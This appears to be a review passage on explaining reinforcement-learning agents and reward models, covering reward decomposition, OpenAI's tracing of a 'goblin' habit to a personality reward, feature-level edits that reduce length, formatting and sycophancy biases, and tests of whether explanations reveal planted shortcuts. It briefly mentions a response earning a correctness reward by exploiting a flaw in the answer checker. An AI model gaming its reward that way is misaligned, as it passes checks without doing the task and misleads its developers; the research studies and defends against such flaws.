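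*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people with no training in AI. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack before seeing it. One group then saw only the agent's move, a second also saw heat maps of what the agent responded to, a third also saw bars showing the value of each reward, and a fourth saw the move with both explanations. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

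Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that heat maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed a fault in the agent's values, and nobody noticed it without them. The agent predicted heavy losses from harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy, although in play it seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. The fault arose because the learning method estimates the value of the policy used in training, which includes random exploratory moves that sometimes hit friendly units.

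Overall, the explanations did not make people better at predicting what the agent would do. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for the other three groups combined.

Septon and colleagues gave participants a task closer to finding out which objective a model serves. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people which of two rewards each agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged Pacman agents. Half the conditions included reward bars. The conditions also differed in whether they showed typical situations or decisive ones, where the choice of action greatly affected the expected reward.

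Reward bars improved the answers in both games (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pacman). Showing decisive situations helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars made no significant difference overall. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the table shows the share of correct answers about these two priorities.

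| | Typical situations | Decisive situations |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| With reward bars | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Even in the best condition, little more than half of the answers were right (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.69). People who saw the bars did better than those who watched videos of decisive situations, but they were no more confident.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to real models. The agents used HRA, so the bars may have misstated the rewards the agents would later collect. In Pacman, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly by looking at the Q-values, which favored people who saw those values as bars.

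### Comparing whole policies

Choosing between finished models requires comparing whole policies, not single actions. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains a policy by what its alternatives would gain and lose. In its example, a robot crosses a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. For each objective, the method looks for a Pareto optimal route that improves that objective by a chosen amount, then reports what would get worse. It might report that another route would be 5 minutes shorter but would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and that this trade is not worthwhile by the planner's criteria. If no route can improve an objective, the explanation includes that too.

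The same kind of comparison would show that choosing between AMRP and DRBO-delta, two of Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3 models, means trading accuracy against format and length. A developer could then decide whether to accept that tradeoff, whereas choosing by the average settles it without showing it.

In a user study with 99 valid participants, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each person a price for every unit of delay, collision and intrusion. Participants judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its scores, and 50 people also saw the contrastive explanations. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with different priorities from the user's. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies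 these rates of correct answers:

| | Robot shared the user's priorities | Robot had other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68% | 44% |
| Scores and alternatives | 89% | 75% |

With scores alone, people were right less than half the time when the robot was pursuing the wrong priorities, and they were no less confident. Scores for one policy don't show whether a better one was available. However, the participants had an exact list of how much each objective should count, and few designers of language models could write one.

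Contrastive explanations describe what a policy achieves but not which behaviour achieves it. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to link behaviour to outcomes. They record a trained agent, cut the recordings into 20-step segments and group similar segments into clusters. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and other copies that each leave out a different cluster. If leaving out a cluster raises one reward and lowers another, the behaviour in that cluster probably affects the trade-off between them.

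One of their agents controls a running robot and earns separate rewards for speed and for saving energy. The table shows three copies trained with equal weights.

| Segments used in training | Speed reward | Energy reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All except cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| All except cluster 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The recordings are consistent with the numbers, since the hops save energy and the strides gain speed. But the results describe the copies, which can differ from the original agent. For a swimming robot with most of the weight on energy, the original earned 51.3 for speed and the copy trained on all segments earned 69.8. That gap is about as large as the biggest drop from leaving out a cluster, which brought the copy's reward down to 50.3. The method also requires a new training run for every cluster.

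Two policies can score nearly the same on every objective and still behave differently, much like the copies of BERT with equal accuracy. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The map has treasures on both sides, so policies with similar scores can travel in opposite directions. A breakdown into treasure and time would not show which direction a policy took, even if one side were hostile water.

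To find such pairs, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and train a network to map each run to a point, with similar runs close together. They average each policy's points and flag pairs of policies that are close in reward but far apart in behaviour. In one flagged pair, from a set of 160 policies for a hopping robot, one policy lunged forward with large movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. Closeness in reward matched closeness in behaviour well overall, with scores of about 0.95 where 1 is a perfect match, so the scores gave little sign of these exceptions. The method does not determine whether a difference matters, so someone still has to watch the flagged policies.

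### Tracing a habit in ChatGPT

GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the language model experiments described earlier, doesn't learn Q-values, but developers can still compare the logged reward profiles of two responses to the same prompt. This shows which response scored higher on each reward in training, but not what the model computed when it wrote the responses.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers and asked for a check of its verbal habits to include them. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4.

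OpenAI first looked at where the words occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt that asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did. The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, which suggested that something in training was reinforcing it.

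The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, it tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred, since reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will stay within the condition where it was rewarded. Some highly rewarded responses mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and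 this could strengthen the habit further. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the words.

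There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward gave these outputs higher scores, because each comparison held the task constant. It is less clear that the creature words themselves raised the scores. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised the scores. Replacing only the creature words in a response and scoring it again would help to separate these two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also does not report training a model with only that reward removed, which would show how much of the habit the reward caused.

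### When the parts do not add up

OpenAI could single out one reward because it had a separate score for the Nerdy personality. If a single reward model had rated overall quality, there would have been no components to compare. Developers also need to plan for reward decomposition, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe as something the designer sets up before the agent starts learning. Someone with only the finished model usually lacks the reward functions needed to reconstruct the components.

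Even with every reward logged, a breakdown into a sum is exact only if training summed the rewards. Li and colleagues' gate, for example, gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. Suppose a developer wants to know how much of the difference between a correct short answer (1 point) and a wrong long one (0 points) is due to brevity. Starting from the wrong long answer, correcting it adds 0.5, and then shortening it adds another 0.5. If the answer is shortened first, that adds nothing, and correcting it then adds the full 1. Averaging the two orders gives brevity a credit of 0.25, but averaging is a convention.

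The standardised parts do add up, but they can differ greatly from the logged rewards, because standardising can magnify a trivial difference in length, as Leng and colleagues found. A developer who compared the logged rewards might then conclude that length hardly mattered, even if it was the only thing separating the responses. The breakdown therefore has to use the values that training acted on.

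A breakdown also depends on each reward measuring what it is named for. If a response earns the correctness reward by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks answers, the breakdown will attribute its success to correctness. Training a separate copy of the model on each reward, as Li and colleagues do to choose an anchor, can expose crude exploits like this.

Finally, the parts show which objective a behaviour served, but not which feature earned the reward. Milani and colleagues suggest combining reward decomposition with methods that identify the training experiences behind each part. In OpenAI's case, people had already noticed the word "goblin" and used the breakdown to trace it to the reward. Starting from a reward and finding a feature that nobody has noticed is harder, and for a learned reward it may require looking inside the reward model.

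## What can be read from inside a reward model?

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score, and train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, so the preferred response should end up with the higher score.

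In most open reward models the new last layer, called the reward head, is linear:

r = w · h + b.

Here h is a list of the network's internal values at the last token of the response (4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a constant. Any way of writing h as a sum therefore also splits the score into parts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library based on this idea.

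One such sum comes from the structure of the network. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, and h is the final total. The score is therefore

r = w · e + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a_L + w · m_L) + b,

where e is the starting representation of the last token, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer l. In a network with 32 layers, each of the 64 blocks gets a positive or negative share. The shares add up exactly only if w includes a rescaling step that the network applies just before the head. That step divides h by a measure of its own size, so strictly the weights differ from one response to the next.

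A sparse autoencoder gives another way to split the score into a sum, because it approximates h as a combination of feature directions. A feature with value fᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score. For example, if a feature labelled "bold text" has w · d = 0.2 and a value of 3 on some response, it adds 0.6 points. Since w · d is the same for every response, a researcher can list the features that raise the score without running the model. The split is only approximate because the autoencoder does not reconstruct h perfectly.

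### Nineteen objectives and a gate

ArmoRM, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, has 19 sets of head weights instead of one. Each produces a score for one objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity. A gate, which is a small network that depends only on the prompt, outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a final correction for bias, the score for prompt x is

r = g₁(x)(w₁ · h) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉ · h).

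This is a weighted sum of a reward profile, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. The 19 scores and the gate's weights show how much each objective contributed to a response's score, but not what in the response led to that score.

The directions w₁ to w₁₉ don't always show which objectives conflict. Nadaf's library compares two directions by their cosine, and classes them as aligned above 0.5, orthogonal between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict below −0.3. If the cosine is −1, any change to h that raises one score lowers the other. For less extreme values, whether the scores conflict depends on how real responses differ from each other. Suppose h had only two values, and the brevity score used the first and the thoroughness score the second. The directions would be at right angles, but the scores would conflict in practice if the first value tended to fall when the second rose. The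 directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, so the library would class them as in conflict, but if responses differ only in the first value, both scores rise and fall together.

In general, the covariance between two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h over the responses being scored. Training changes the policy's responses and therefore Σ, so objectives can come into conflict even though the reward model stays the same.

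Nadaf found no conflict in either ArmoRM or a model with a single head. But the comparison used four directions instead of ArmoRM's own 19. Each was the average difference in h between better and worse responses for one quality: helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. The cosines between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 for the single-head model and from 0.34 to 0.95 for ArmoRM. All four directions point from rejected responses towards preferred ones, so some agreement was to be expected.

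### Comparing two reward models

The single-head model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork). Nadaf ran both models on about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Nadaf replaced ArmoRM's gated combination with the plain average of its 19 directions, so the ArmoRM results may not hold for the score the model gives on a particular prompt.

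To find where in the network a preference forms, Nadaf multiplied the running total after each layer by w and measured how far through the network the gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened 90% to 93% of the way through, depending on the quality. In ArmoRM the averages were between 64% and 78%, with much more variation between pairs. Even when the gap appears late, earlier layers may already hold the information in a form that doesn't yet line up with w.

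Nadaf also listed the ten blocks that most often had large shares for each quality, and measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of blocks on both by the number on at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and from 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that the single-head model uses the same components for every quality, while the multi-objective one has components specific to each. The contrast is milder when counted in blocks, since any two lists shared nine or ten blocks in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. With only one model of each kind, it is also unclear whether the number of objectives caused the difference.

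When the same content came in a hedged and an authoritative version, Skywork scored the authoritative one lower (an effect size of −2.08) and ArmoRM scored it higher (+2.40). Markdown formatting also lowered Skywork's scores (−0.95) and raised ArmoRM's (+0.91). Each figure comes from two pairs of responses, and the probes for other biases used one to three pairs. The effect size is the average change in score divided by the spread of the changes, so with two pairs, a large value may mean only that the score changed by a similar amount in both.

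Another measurement in the same study conflicts with the probe's finding that confident wording lowered Skywork's score. Nadaf used contrasting examples to find a direction in h for confidence, and adding multiples of it to h raised the score. The score also rose along the direction for hedging, which ought to be nearly the opposite of confidence, and along the directions for agreement, verbosity, helpfulness and formality. The six directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after. By default the library adds the direction at the last layer, where a linear head makes the score change in a nearly straight line whichever direction is added. The straight-line rise may therefore not be strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a direction, though Nadaf takes it as such.

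### Why a large share can have a small effect

A block's share is the amount it added to the score, which can differ from how much the score would drop without it. To measure that drop, Nadaf used activation patching. While the model scored the preferred response, the library replaced one block's output with the same block's output on the rejected response and recorded the change in score. Nadaf repeated this for all 64 blocks, ranked them by effect and by share, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which would be 1 if they were identical.

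| | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A block's share did not predict its effect, and in Skywork the blocks with larger shares tended to have smaller effects. For helpfulness, Skywork's last three feed-forward blocks had the three largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but the three largest effects came from blocks in the first two layers (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points).

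Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Suppose an early block detects that a response refuses a dangerous request. Its output is perpendicular to w, so its own share of the score is 0, but a late block uses that output and adds 4 points. A still later block adds those points only if they are missing. Replacing the early block's output removes all 4 points, so that block has an effect of 4 despite its share of 0. Replacing the first late block's output leaves the score unchanged, so its effect is 0 even though its share is 4.

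Redundancy cannot explain the whole result, however. Only the rescaling step and the head come after the last feed-forward block, so no later block can compensate for a change to its output. Replacing that output at the last token should change the score by roughly the block's share of the gap, yet Nadaf reports effects near zero for the late feed-forward blocks with the largest shares. These near-zero effects may come from how the library aligns the two responses. It replaces outputs token by token from the start and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its own output, so a swap in the last layer cannot change the score, which depends only on that token.

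In the early layers, the same procedure replaces the block's output across much of the text. An effect of 30.31 points is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses (6.4), so the replacement may have put the network into a state that no real response would produce. Nadaf's library includes a check for such states.

Each correlation in the table comes from a single preference pair. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes, while computing the shares took 10 seconds, which may be why Nadaf tested so few pairs. Nadaf acknowledges this limit and advises researchers to use shares for exploration and patching for causal claims. That advice is sound even if the negative correlations turn out to be specific to these pairs, because the refusal example shows that the two measures can disagree.

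### Giving the features names

Changing w avoids the problem of compensation, because it leaves h as it was. Every score changes by exactly the change in w multiplied by h. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model called SARM that takes advantage of this. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and attached the reward head to the feature values themselves:

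r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

The split into features is exact here because the model computes the score without reconstructing h. Zhang and colleagues then trained the head and the remaining Llama layers on preference data, keeping the autoencoder fixed. A model with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 71.8 for Skywork. Building in features didn't make the model less accurate, but the method requires training a new reward model and can't be applied to an existing one.

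GPT-4o named the features based on text on which they were active. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. Although the arithmetic is exact, the names are interpretations. For example, a feature named "Ethical considerations" was also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If a developer raised its weight to encourage ethical answers, the reward model might also reward a polite closing line.

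Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of control by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. They did not report whether the edited model ranked responses more accurately, and did not train a policy on it.

Features can also help clean a reward model's training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the models' activations. They looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, asked GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety, and kept 32. They scored each pair by how much more the preferred response activated the safe features and the rejected response activated the unsafe ones. They then dropped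 the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and trained new reward models on the rest.

The safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Chat scores rose by more than a point. Dropping pairs at random gave the smaller model safety scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so its gain is modest but larger than that variation. Here too, the feature names may mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but by Shi and colleagues' measure it was more active in the preferred responses. A feature that detects a harmful topic may well be active when a response warns against it.

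### Removing a bias towards formatting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, suppress features inside a finished reward model without any retraining. Their main target is the tendency to give Markdown, such as headings and bold text, a higher score than plain text with the same content. The method has three steps:

1. Generate 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text.
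2. Pass both through the reward model and a published sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1. Give each feature a score that is high if Markdown raises its value a lot on average and by a similar amount in every pair. Keep the ten highest.
3. When the model scores a new response, set those ten features to zero and replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies formatting separately from quality. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six Llama reward models. The last row is for a simpler method that uses no autoencoder and subtracts the average difference between activations for Markdown and plain text.

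| | Better response has more formatting | Same formatting | Worse response has more formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features suppressed | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The middle column is the best measure of the edit's side effects, because formatting gives no clue to the right answer there. Accuracy in that column fell by only one point. The five-point drop in the first column comes mostly from losing a shortcut that happened to give the right answer. If formatting had no effect, the first and last columns would be about equal. Suppressing the features reduced the gap between them from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained.

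The simpler method did far more damage. It reduced accuracy to near chance on pairs with the same formatting, and in two models it reversed the bias into a strong one towards plain text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with signals of quality, and that the autoencoder separates the two better.

Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the first few layers. Automatic labels would not always have identified them. One feature was labelled "data structures and functions in programming", but it activated most strongly on the symbols for bold and italic text. Comparing matched pairs found this feature, but searching the labels for the word "formatting" would have missed it.

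Suppressing features chosen for one reward model can make another less accurate. Sun and colleagues found ten features in a Skywork model and suppressed them in Tulu, another reward model based on Llama 3.1. Tulu's accuracy on pairs with the same formatting fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, compared with 73.6% when they suppressed features selected for Tulu itself. The models share many features, but those features affect the score differently in each, so a developer would need to repeat the search for each model.

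*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to small changes in wording that reverse a model's preference without changing the meaning. For some test cases, the paper adds a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and adds a warning to the better one. For others, it uses gradients to find the words that most affect the score, then has GPT-4o replace them until the preference flips. This second method doesn't require anyone to name a bias in advance.

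The paper calls a feature unstable if the difference in its value between the two responses shifts a lot, on average, when the wording changes. It proposes two corrections. One suppresses the features whose values rise most when the wording changes, and the other trains a small network that uses all the features to adjust the score. The paper reports that both substantially reduce wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination while preserving performance on unaltered responses.

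### Editing the reward head

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only w. They consider seven attributes that can bias a score, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They train an autoencoder in which one value, z, tracks each attribute. For length, z has to follow the difference in word count between two responses and move in the right direction when someone lengthens or shortens a response.

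The next step is to find out how the score depends on z. Let C be the covariance between h and z over a large set of ordinary responses. The covariance between the score and z is then w · C. The edit subtracts part of C from the head:

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

Multiplying both sides by C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). With λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with the attribute in those responses. With λ = 0.5, half the dependence remains, and with λ above 1, the dependence changes sign. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

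For a new data set, the method chooses up to four edits. It favours attributes that correlate strongly with the score and whose edits change scores most, and it doesn't require data on which responses people preferred. The two-point limit also applies to the combined edit. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose superficial biases. The middle column shows results for the better of two methods that retrain the reward model.

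| Benchmark | Unedited | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, worse response has more formatting | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, and it is also the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built this benchmark from pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter one and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, so a higher score could come from removing a length bias or from reversing it. The length edit did reverse the bias in the smallest reward model, where it used λ = 1.5, which leaves a dependence half as strong in the opposite direction. On this benchmark, editing a single attribute gained that model 4.0 points with λ = 1 and 16.4 with the λ that the method chose. Averaged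 over the five models, though, λ = 1 gave 12.6 of the 15.7 points gained from a single edit, so reversal does not account for most of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tried subtracting d, the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute, instead of C. This improved accuracy on the three benchmarks by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for C. A feature's contribution, w · d, can therefore be a poor measure of how much the score depends on the attribute the feature is named after. Longer responses differ from shorter ones in many features, and C includes all of them. Some of those features may reflect real quality, such as completeness, so subtracting C can also remove something worth keeping. The limit on lost accuracy is meant to prevent this.

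### Training a policy on the edited model

Nadaf leaves open whether an edit to a reward model would carry over to a policy trained on it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small language models with GRPO, once with the original Mistral-7B reward model and once with the edited one. The two runs were otherwise identical. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 new prompts.

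| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Both policies trained on the edited reward model gave 15 or 16 fewer wordy responses per 100 than those trained on the original, and the judge rated their quality about the same or slightly higher. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the differences are only four and eight responses. Qwen3-4B still became slightly wordier than before training, so the edit reduced the pressure towards long answers but may not have removed it.

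A longer run could reveal weaknesses that did not appear in 80 rounds. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of N responses from a fixed pool. When N increased from 16 to 256, the share of needlessly wordy choices with the edited model rose from 55% to 59% for Qwen3-4B and from 57% to 62% for Llama-3.2-3B. This may mean that stronger selection exploits some remaining bias, although the average length of the chosen responses hardly changed.

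The choice of reward model also favoured the method. Mistral-7B had the lowest score of the five on Arena-StyleConflict before editing (20.3%) and gained the most from the edit (to 56.1%). A policy trained on a reward model with a weaker bias would probably change less.

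## Can explanations find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Researchers knew what to look for when they reduced reward models' biases towards length and formatting, but a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually doesn't. To test whether explanations would help such a buyer, researchers plant a shortcut in a model, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. Most of these tests use classifiers, because adding a tag to an image or a word to a sentence is easy.

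### Wolves, snow and a clever horse

Two earlier demonstrations had raised hopes that explanations could find such shortcuts. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. LIME hides random parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier, and their heat maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs.

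Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retell both cases. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar heat maps from many images. A person can then look at a few typical strategies instead of thousands of maps.

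Success stories like these don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, or how often they highlight something the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo and colleagues add that in many of these cases, people already knew about the shortcut or suspected it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations without that advantage by planting three signals, one at a time, in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hospital tag and a pattern of vertical stripes were easy to see, but the third signal, a blurred background, was much harder to notice. Each signal marked a single class.

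They then sorted the trained networks by spurious score, the share of images that switch to the marked class when the signal is added. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal. A network that relies only partly on a signal would fall between the cut-offs, so the tests cover only clear cases.

For heat maps, they measured how alike two maps look with an index called structural similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

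- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map, for an image with the signal, with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's map would look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network would look as suspicious as the spurious one.

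The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
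| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image. They did badly on the blur, although how badly is uncertain. Another table in the paper's appendix, which appears to report the same comparison under a different name, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur.

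The methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps with the ideal map of the tag and found a similarity above 0.4 for every method and data set. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 on normal networks and 0.71 on spurious ones, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heat maps give no warning of an unknown tag. Their figures support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks on untagged images was below 0.4, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps differed. But two normal networks trained from different random seeds might differ just as much. Without that comparison, an inspector can't tell whether an unusual map indicates a shortcut.

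### Concepts and training examples

TCAV tests concepts that the user supplies. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues also supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, the scores showed that the spurious networks relied on it and did not falsely flag normal networks. The scores did not show reliance on the blur. When the researchers compared only the scores for ordinary concepts, a statistical test could not tell spurious networks from normal ones for any of the signals.

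Even when the user names the right concepts, TCAV scores may not closely match how much the model relies on them. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images and compared TCAV scores with the block's effect on the classifiers. The correlation was −0.42 on one data set and 0.27 on another.

Training-point ranking did better on the blur. For all three signals, when the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a spurious network contained it too. But someone has to choose such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common quality check, which counts how many top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, could mislead them. This count was higher for the spurious networks, probably because all the training images with the signal belonged to one class, so the check made the flawed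 networks look better.

### Why clean images give little warning

When an X-ray has no tag, a network that has learned to use both the tag and the bones must rely on the bones, so its heat map may look much like a normal network's. The map could highlight the empty corner, since a missing tag is evidence against pre-puberty, but a faint patch over a dark background is easy to overlook. The inspector also has to choose the right class to explain, because the tag affects the pre-puberty score most directly.

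The other two methods have the same limitation. If a test image is untagged, there is no particular reason to expect training-point ranking to place tagged training images higher, and TCAV returns scores only for the concepts someone supplies.

The unknown-signal measure is a severe test because the inspector doesn't suspect the tag and has no images that contain it. Someone with the training data would have a much easier task, since every pre-puberty hand in it has a tag. The severe version is realistic for a hospital that receives only the finished model and tries it on its own X-rays.

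### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows median ratings.

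| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning. When warned, only the people who saw TCAV scores did, perhaps because TCAV can show the suspected signal's name next to a score.

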